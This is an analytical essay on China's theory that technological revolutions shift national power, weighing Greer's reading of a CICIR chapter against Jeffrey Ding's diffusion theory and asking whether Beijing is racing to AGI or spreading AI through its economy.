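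In this argument, technology lets a country make use of its size. A poor country can catch up by copying. The chapter's example is Samuel Slater, who went to the United States in 1789 and built a British spinning machine from memory. But to become the dominant power, a country needs revolutionary innovations of its own, as Britain and the United States had. China missed technological revolutions for five hundred years, and the analysts think the new round gives it the chance to become the world's centre of science.

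In support, they write that technology contributed 20 to 40% to developed economies before the 1950s and 60 to 80% in the 1960s, and that it accounted for seven-eighths of the growth in American output per head in the first half of the 20th century. The translators could find no citation for any of the chapter's economic statistics. The two claims are also hard to reconcile, since the first puts technology's contribution in rich countries before the 1950s at no more than 40%, while the second puts it at almost 90% in the richest one. Part of the gap may arise because the American figure measures growth per head, which leaves out whatever a country gains just by having more workers.

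The seven-eighths matches a famous result that the economist Robert Solow published in 1957. Solow's method starts from the growth of output and subtracts what extra capital and labour can explain:

residual = output growth − a × capital growth − (1 − a) × labour growth

Here *a* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Economists call the residual "total factor productivity growth" and often treat it as technical progress, but it also includes any other source of growth that was not subtracted, such as better schooling and better management. Nor does it distinguish a country's own inventions from those it copied, so a country that copied every machine it used could have a large residual. Even if the figures are right, then, they support Greer's first premise, that technology matters a great deal to growth, but not his second, that the rewards go to whoever leaps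 first.

In the introduction that Greer quotes, the translators are struck that the chapter has no general discussion of military strategy, taxation, national debt or espionage, and that it does not explain the rise of great powers by alliances or conquest. Greer finds this remarkable in a book on national security from an intelligence ministry's think tank. He is right about debt and strategy, but the analysts do not leave out alliances entirely. They credit American support for much of Japan's rise and blame Argentina's decline partly on its siding with Britain instead of the United States in 1944. They value allies as a source of markets and technology. Their last section praises strong leaders, Xi above all, and the translators call it a "long and transparent justification" for concentrating power in his hands. The rest of the chapter calls for caution too, because the analysts may also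 have written about technology to please him.

### Inventing first or spreading widest

Jeffrey Ding, a professor at George Washington University, accepts that technological revolutions move power between nations, but disputes how. In the usual theory, a country rises by dominating a few new industries early, which scholars call "leading sectors", and collecting monopoly-like profits from them. According to Wellisz's (2024) summary in *Tomorrow’s Electricity*, Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* instead emphasizes general-purpose technologies and how widely a country adopts them. These technologies, of which electricity is the standard example, keep improving, have uses in most parts of the economy and combine well with other inventions.

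*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's historical cases. Britain did well in the first industrial revolution because it had many mechanical and civil engineers, and associations that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, which helped machinery spread from trade to trade. In the second, Germany had the top chemists, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools through its factories and applying basic chemical processes across many industries. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and, according to leading-sector theory, should have passed the United States. Ding attributes its failure to do so to computers spreading faster and further through the American economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* adds that America had a broad supply of software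 engineers and computer scientists to put computers to use.

CICIR's chronology fits Ding's argument better than it fits the lesson Greer takes from the chapter. The analysts place the great age of French science between the mid-18th and mid-19th centuries, when Britain was the country industrializing. German science surged from the 1820s, but Germany never became the leading power. The United States was the world's largest manufacturer by 1900 but replaced Germany as the centre of science only in the 1920s. By their figures, Britain passed China in manufacturing only around 1860, about a century after the first industrial revolution began. Ding expects such delays because economies take decades to reorganize around a new technology.

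Ding's theory has also drawn objections. Daniel Drezner, of Tufts University, argues that it works only in hindsight, since nobody can say beforehand which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, and that it leaves out politics. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, want the theory to identify which institutions are good at spreading technology without first looking at where it spread. They also ask whether the spread of technology follows ambition or war rather than preceding them. David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States, which would make Japan a poor test of either theory. CICIR argues that Japan was too small, an explanation that requires no theory of diffusion.

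All sides of this argument have few cases to draw on. A new leading power emerged with each of the first two industrial revolutions, but during the third the United States was already the leading power and remained so. The proposed law of history may be true, but two cases, Britain and the United States, can't establish it, particularly when Ding can explain both without attributing either country's rise to inventing first.

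The two theories imply different policies for China. Greer's second premise implies that the country should spend heavily to reach the frontier before anyone else, while Ding's theory implies that it should train many competent engineers and get existing technology into ordinary firms. Xi asked for some of both in 2016, when he told scientists to be first in the world and also called for turning their results into commercial products. In an interview that Schneider hosted, Ding argued that China is less able to spread technology than to innovate.

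### Two bets

Greer doesn't share the Politburo's confidence. He and Yu describe the strategy as a bet that the world is on the verge of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, and a second bet that China will lead it. The first bet could fail even if the theory of history is sound, because by the Party's own count such revolutions come about once a century. Greer isn't sure the count is right, because he thinks computers, the most recent example, changed the world far less than steam or electricity did.

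Greer bases his warning on other communist governments that made similar bets. In *More on Xi Jinping’s Industrial Drive + London Meet Up*, an excerpt from his interview with the German Marshall Fund, he describes two ways such a bet can go wrong. Around 1970, several Eastern European countries, including East Germany and Poland, borrowed heavily to become manufacturing centres for the world. The new industries disappointed, the debts came due, and in the 1980s governments had to impose austerity on people who were already discontented. The Soviet Union hoped to lead the computer revolution and failed. Some economists think the hope did more damage than the failure, because conservatives under Brezhnev could always put off painful reforms while they waited for new technology to restore growth.

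Greer's readers disputed the history. One argued that the Soviets were right to pursue technology but bad at it for institutional reasons, and would have fallen behind faster had they not tried. A reply in the thread said that the Eastern Bloc is the easier case, since its regimes would almost certainly have been better off without the loans. Others doubted that debt was the cause. One put the Soviet Union's foreign debt at only $66 billion and blamed Gorbachev, Chernobyl, the Afghan war and Western pressure. Another cited the 1980s collapse in oil prices. A reader who knew East Germany well wrote that much of its borrowing had paid for housing and washing machines, and that its uncovered foreign debt was about 20 billion, less than the city of West Berlin owed. Another commenter blamed the Western embargo on technology and added that the West has no such leverage over China. That claim is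 hard to reconcile with the technology war Greer describes in the same year.

These replies weaken the debt story, which never fit China well because China lends more to the rest of the world than it borrows. They don't address the comparison with Brezhnev, which is more worrying. When Li Qiang moved domestic demand down the list in 2024, he put off a problem the Party recognizes in favour of technologies that might make it easier to solve. One of Greer's commenters thought Marxists were prone to this. A theory built on productive forces explains much more about how goods are produced than about who will buy them.

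The Party studies the Soviet collapse obsessively, but mostly for lessons that are not about technology. Xi's preferred explanation is that Soviet Party members stopped believing and became corrupt. Greer rarely sees Chinese analysts discuss countries that tried to lead a technological revolution and failed. They study the winners, above all the United States, and studying only winners leads people to overrate the winners' strategy.

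Greer draws one hopeful conclusion, which he left out of the Foreign Policy essay for lack of space. Some analysts think China could be ready for war by 2027. If its leaders reason as CICIR does, they will not know for years after that whether they are leading the new revolution, and their plan works best "if those are years of peace". Greer had tied peace to Xi's faith in globalization in 2020, but here he ties it to how long technological change takes. A commenter worried that the Party might share the common belief that wars speed up invention. The second premise also poses a difficulty, because a government that believed the first to leap would take most of the gains, and saw a rival about to leap, would have much less reason to wait than one that expected to win.

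## What the theory implies for how Beijing values AI

In 2024 Greer described technology as the Politburo's answer to a weak economy, but by 2026 he was describing it as the purpose of the whole system. In *China and the Future of Science*, a 2026 speech to a private gathering of American technologists, he compares a Leninist party to the bus in the film *Speed*, which blows up if it drops below fifty miles an hour. He says such a party has to move fast toward a clear goal or things start to fall apart. Under Mao the goal was first to seize power and then to wage class struggle, and from the 1980s through the 2010s it was to get rich. Greer thinks Xi has now replaced that goal with leading humanity through the next techno-scientific revolution.

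Greer concedes in a note that "economic construction" is still the Party's central task in its formal line, but he argues that the meaning has shifted. In 2017 Xi declared that China's main problem was no longer backward production but unbalanced development, which made room for goals other than growth. In October 2025 the Party's recommendations for the next Five-Year Plan put a modernized industrial system first among its strategic tasks and self-reliance in science and technology second. When Xi explained the recommendations, he called self-reliance "the most important thing" for high-quality development. Under the plan, published in March 2026, national spending on research and development is supposed to grow by more than 7% a year, or about 40% over five years.

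This is better evidence of a high priority than of a new purpose. The plan for 2021 to 2025 had the same 7% target, and a government that still mainly wanted the country to get rich would also put industry first.

Greer also points to what Chinese scientists publish. One ranking he uses orders universities by how many of their papers are among the most-cited 10 percent. In the mid-2000s American universities held six of the top ten places. Now Chinese universities hold eight, with Zhejiang University first, and Harvard, in third, is the only American university. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, tracks research in 74 advanced technologies, including work from companies and national laboratories. In 66 of those technologies, most of the ten leading institutions are Chinese.

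Greer acknowledges that these counts leave out classified research and whatever companies keep secret, and that Chinese scientists, who are under heavy pressure to publish, may cheat or trade citations. He also admits that the United States does much better in rankings based on the proportion of a university's papers that are highly cited. He replies that his listeners have "lost the thread", because what matters is the trend over decades. But growing pressure to publish could also produce a rising trend. His industrial examples are more convincing, because trading citations can't inflate manufacturing output. Chinese researchers began to dominate academic work on batteries more than a decade ago, and China now makes 80% of the world's battery cells, though subsidies and a huge home market may explain that as well as the papers do.

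AI fits Greer's figures badly, because the leading American laboratories keep much of their work secret and still have the best models.

### The lead goose

In 2024 Greer did not think Beijing's hopes rested on AI. He wrote that when Chinese leaders discuss the coming revolution, they mention AI as one item in a long list that includes materials science, plant breeding, neuroscience, quantum computing, green energy and aerospace, and that Xi's rhetoric "privileged" none of them.

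Xi had already singled out AI. About every six weeks the Politburo holds a study session, where an outside expert lectures and Xi gives a speech on the same subject. At the October 2018 session, he said that AI has a "lead goose" effect and that developing it quickly bears on whether China can seize the opportunities of the new revolution, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), a translation of the official account. The Politburo held a second session on AI in April 2025, where Xi called it a strategic technology that is "leading" the revolution, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). No other subject in science and technology had received two sessions by then, according to Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025).

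In 2026 AI's place in Xi's speeches varied with the occasion. On 20 January he told ministers that AI was an "epoch-making" change and compared it to the industrial revolution, but he named quantum computing and biotechnology beside it (Tom's Hardware, *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech*, 2026, relying on the South China Morning Post). Ten days later he spoke at a Politburo study session on future industries. That speech, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026), listed quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence and 6G mobile networks. The list includes AI only as embodied intelligence, meaning AI that operates robots and other machines, perhaps because the session dealt with industries that barely exist yet and AI software is no longer one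 of them.

Xi praised AI most highly in July, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he lists the steam engine, electricity, and the Internet, followed by AI, which he calls a "rare, historic opportunity". He used nearly the same words in 2016 about technological revolutions in general. But anyone opening an AI conference would praise AI, so the speech is weaker evidence of how he values it than what he told the Politburo in 2018.

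Greer's claim was therefore too strong when he made it, but the long list has survived. Xi can rank AI first without giving up the rest, because if AI helps researchers find better materials or build a fusion reactor, spending on AI also advances the other technologies on the list. In 2025 he told the Politburo to use AI to "lead a paradigm shift in scientific research" and to speed up breakthroughs in every field. IGCC's *Inside China's AI for Science Strategy* dates the country's first institute devoted to AI for science to 2021 and finds that Beijing increasingly relies on AI in its plans for scientific breakthroughs.

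### Spreading AI or racing to AGI

Greer's account of the theory leaves open which kind of lead in AI would matter. If the first country to leap takes most of the gains, China should want the most capable models before anyone else has them. If Jeffrey Ding is right that power goes to the country that spreads a technology most widely through its economy, China can let others build the best models as long as its own factories and hospitals make good use of slightly worse ones.

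In the Brookings Institution's *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), Kyle Chan thinks Chinese developers are mostly taking the second course. He says American companies are spending heavily to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, while Chinese companies compete on efficiency, number of users, and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. Government policy encourages this. The "AI Plus" initiative of 2025 supports the use of AI in research, manufacturing, education and health care, and the 2026 Five-Year Plan makes embodied AI a target industry. According to China's State Council, Premier Li Qiang led a study session on AI in February 2026 and urged large-scale commercial use and better coordination of data, computing power and electricity supply.

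Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues that the most capable models will matter most. Its paper *2028* (2026) predicts that transformative AI will have arrived by 2028 and could alter the balance of power among nations. A state with the best model could find weaknesses in a rival's software or coordinate swarms of drones, and could start using such an ability within weeks. The model would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. Most important for the argument, it would help to build its own successor, so a small lead would grow. Anthropic says the Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. The company wants Washington to tighten chip export controls so that the United States can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

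Anthropic sells frontier models, so it has a commercial interest in those controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. It also concedes that adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability are further fronts of the competition, and that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. It objects to the word "race" because a race has a finish line.

How Beijing values AI depends on what China's leaders believe, and the evidence on that is mixed. This question gets confused with whether frontier AI will decide the balance of power, which depends on how the technology develops. Anthropic could be right about the balance of power even if nobody in Beijing agrees.

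China's shortage of computing power is weak evidence for Chan's view that China is not racing to AGI, because American export controls keep the best chips out. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Executives at top Chinese laboratories complain that the shortage is their chief constraint. A company that cannot buy more chips will work on efficiency whether or not it is pursuing AGI, and Chan himself says that necessity explains part of the Chinese approach.

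When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's advanced H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to favour its own chipmakers. If Xi believed that AGI would arrive by 2028 and that the winner would take most of the gains, he should have wanted every chip he could get. The decision makes more sense if he expects a long contest, in which it would be dangerous to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. This is the best evidence that Beijing is not racing to AGI on Anthropic's timetable, though a government can care about frontier AI and still refuse to depend on Nvidia for it.

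Spending is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. By Chan's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, while Anthropic puts Beijing's investment in AI and chips at tens of billions. The figures are hard to compare because the first covers private companies in a single year and the second covers a state over an unspecified period. Xi has also tried to restrain spending. In January 2026 he warned local governments against following trends blindly and "burning money" on future industries, and China already had idle data centres. But his warning was about waste, and a government could give it while spending heavily on its best laboratories.

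The speeches contain evidence for both sides. The official summaries of the 2018 and 2025 study sessions do not mention AGI, and the 2025 session emphasized applications. But at that session Xi also spoke of winning "superiority" in AI and mastering its basic theory, which goes beyond using other people's inventions well.

The strongest evidence for Anthropic's view is the aims of the Chinese laboratories. Chan names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to the general lack of interest in AGI. These are large exceptions, because developers around the world build on both companies' models. Chinese laboratories have also stayed close to the frontier. Anthropic and other American companies complain that they have done this partly by training on the outputs of American models. Anthropic cites estimates that put the best American models at least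 several months ahead.

Some of China's leading companies are trying to reach the frontier with the chips they have, while Beijing mostly pushes for AI to spread. Given Greer's second premise, that whoever leaps first gains a disproportionate share, one would expect Beijing to be in more of a hurry. Xi may think that AGI is far off, or that the leap will come from many technologies at once. Or he may think, as Ding does, that using a technology widely matters more than having it first.

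### Steel, spider silk and software

Greer doubts how much AI can do. He calls a technology revolutionary only if it changes the physical basis of a society. In his 2022 essay *Has Technological Progress Stalled?* he gave examples such as mud giving way to concrete, wood to steel and carts to cars, and wrote that the next boom would come from new materials, new ways of moving things or new sources of energy. Better information and organization would not be enough. By this standard, AI matters as much as an industrial revolution only if it leads to advances in such fields. Greer imagines synthetic spider silk replacing the steel in skyscrapers, and observes that most people who predict a large economic impact from AI don't like to talk about this sort of change.

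Calvin McCarter, replying to Greer in *On AI, biology, and China's prospects for…*, accepts Greer's standard but thinks AI is the most likely way to meet it. New materials and energy sources depend on complex physical systems whose behaviour is hard to work out from their parts, and McCarter argues that only AI can model such systems. He also thinks China and the United States are about equally well placed to use AI this way.

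Researchers have good reason to want such models. Anandkumar (2026) points out in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* that Earth's physical processes interact across more than twelve orders of magnitude in space and time, and that modelling them requires AI that captures the fine detail accurately. Existing methods are still far from this. A physics blog post, *AI/ML, multiscale modeling, and emergence* (2026), explains where they fall short. Physicists can use quantum mechanics to calculate how a small number of atoms behave, and machine learning can turn those calculations into approximate forces between atoms, which makes larger and longer simulations possible. But it is still very difficult to derive the equations for a flowing liquid, or the conditions under which a material melts, from these simulations. McCarter may be right that only AI will be able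 to do this, but it had not yet done so when the post appeared in February.

AI's most striking results of 2026 were in mathematics, which Kohli (2026) examines alongside biology and materials science in an essay on where AI helps science and where it still has to improve. In September OpenAI published a proof, found by some 10,000 AI agents, that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force (Live Science, September 2026). This solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But it does not yet count by Greer's standard, because it settled a question about what those equations imply and did not show how to derive them from the behaviour of atoms or how to build a better turbine.

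The measured effect on productivity is also small so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and he called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Greer associates a true revolution with growth of more than 10% a year. But economies took decades to reorganize around electricity, so weak figures in 2026 don't show that AI will fall short of that later. In 2018 Xi called for AI to raise "the productivity of all factors", and that may take a long time.

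China's emphasis on putting AI into machines brings it somewhat closer to Greer's standard than chatbots alone would. Xi said in Shanghai that AI was moving "from the digital world into the physical world", and Chinese companies are preparing to build humanoid robots by the thousands. Still, driverless trucks and welding robots automate work with existing machines and materials, such as trucks and steel, without replacing them with new ones.

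McCarter's second claim, that the two countries are evenly matched, depends on the measure. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reported that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. The United States has far more computing power. China's factories and well-equipped universities would help it if progress in materials depends mainly on laboratories that can make and test a model's candidates, but much less if progress depends mainly on the size of the model.

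Greer's yardstick also measures only changes in the economy, which is too narrow for a theory about which nations lead. AI might shift power between states well before it changes how anyone builds. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An intelligence service could use the same ability to break into foreign networks, which would be a real advantage even without wider economic change.

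### War and the timetable

Greer's inference that Beijing's strategy favours peace beyond 2027 rests on how long a technological revolution takes, and Xi's recent statements support a long timescale. In January 2026 Xi said that future industries have "long cultivation cycles" and told officials to start with what is easy and near. The Five-Year Plan runs to 2030. Greer's figures on publications also support his inference, although he does not use them for it. If China's scientists are overtaking America's, a Chinese leader who expects the trend to continue has a good reason not to disrupt it with a war.

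A faster timetable for AI would weaken the inference. If Anthropic is right, Beijing could know by 2028 whether it is leading, and Anthropic wants an American lead that grows as models help build better models. Chinese leaders would have less reason to be patient if they came to believe this. So far they don't seem to believe it, since they turned away chips that would have helped them in a short race.

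Taiwan makes the problem worse, because its chipmaker TSMC is one of the companies behind the American lead in computing power. A war there could stop production, and the United States might lose more than China, because export controls already deny China the best chips. Someone in Beijing who thought computing power would decide everything could see this as an argument for war. Acting on it would be reckless, because war would endanger the foreign markets, equipment and scientific contacts that China's own plan needs, and Chinese laboratories still want foreign chips.

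Greer also claims only that the plan "succeeds most readily" in peace. He does not say that Xi would put the plan ahead of everything else, and Xi has said since 2013 that China will not trade away its core interests. If Taiwan declared independence, Xi might go to war even knowing that the war would set Chinese science back by years.
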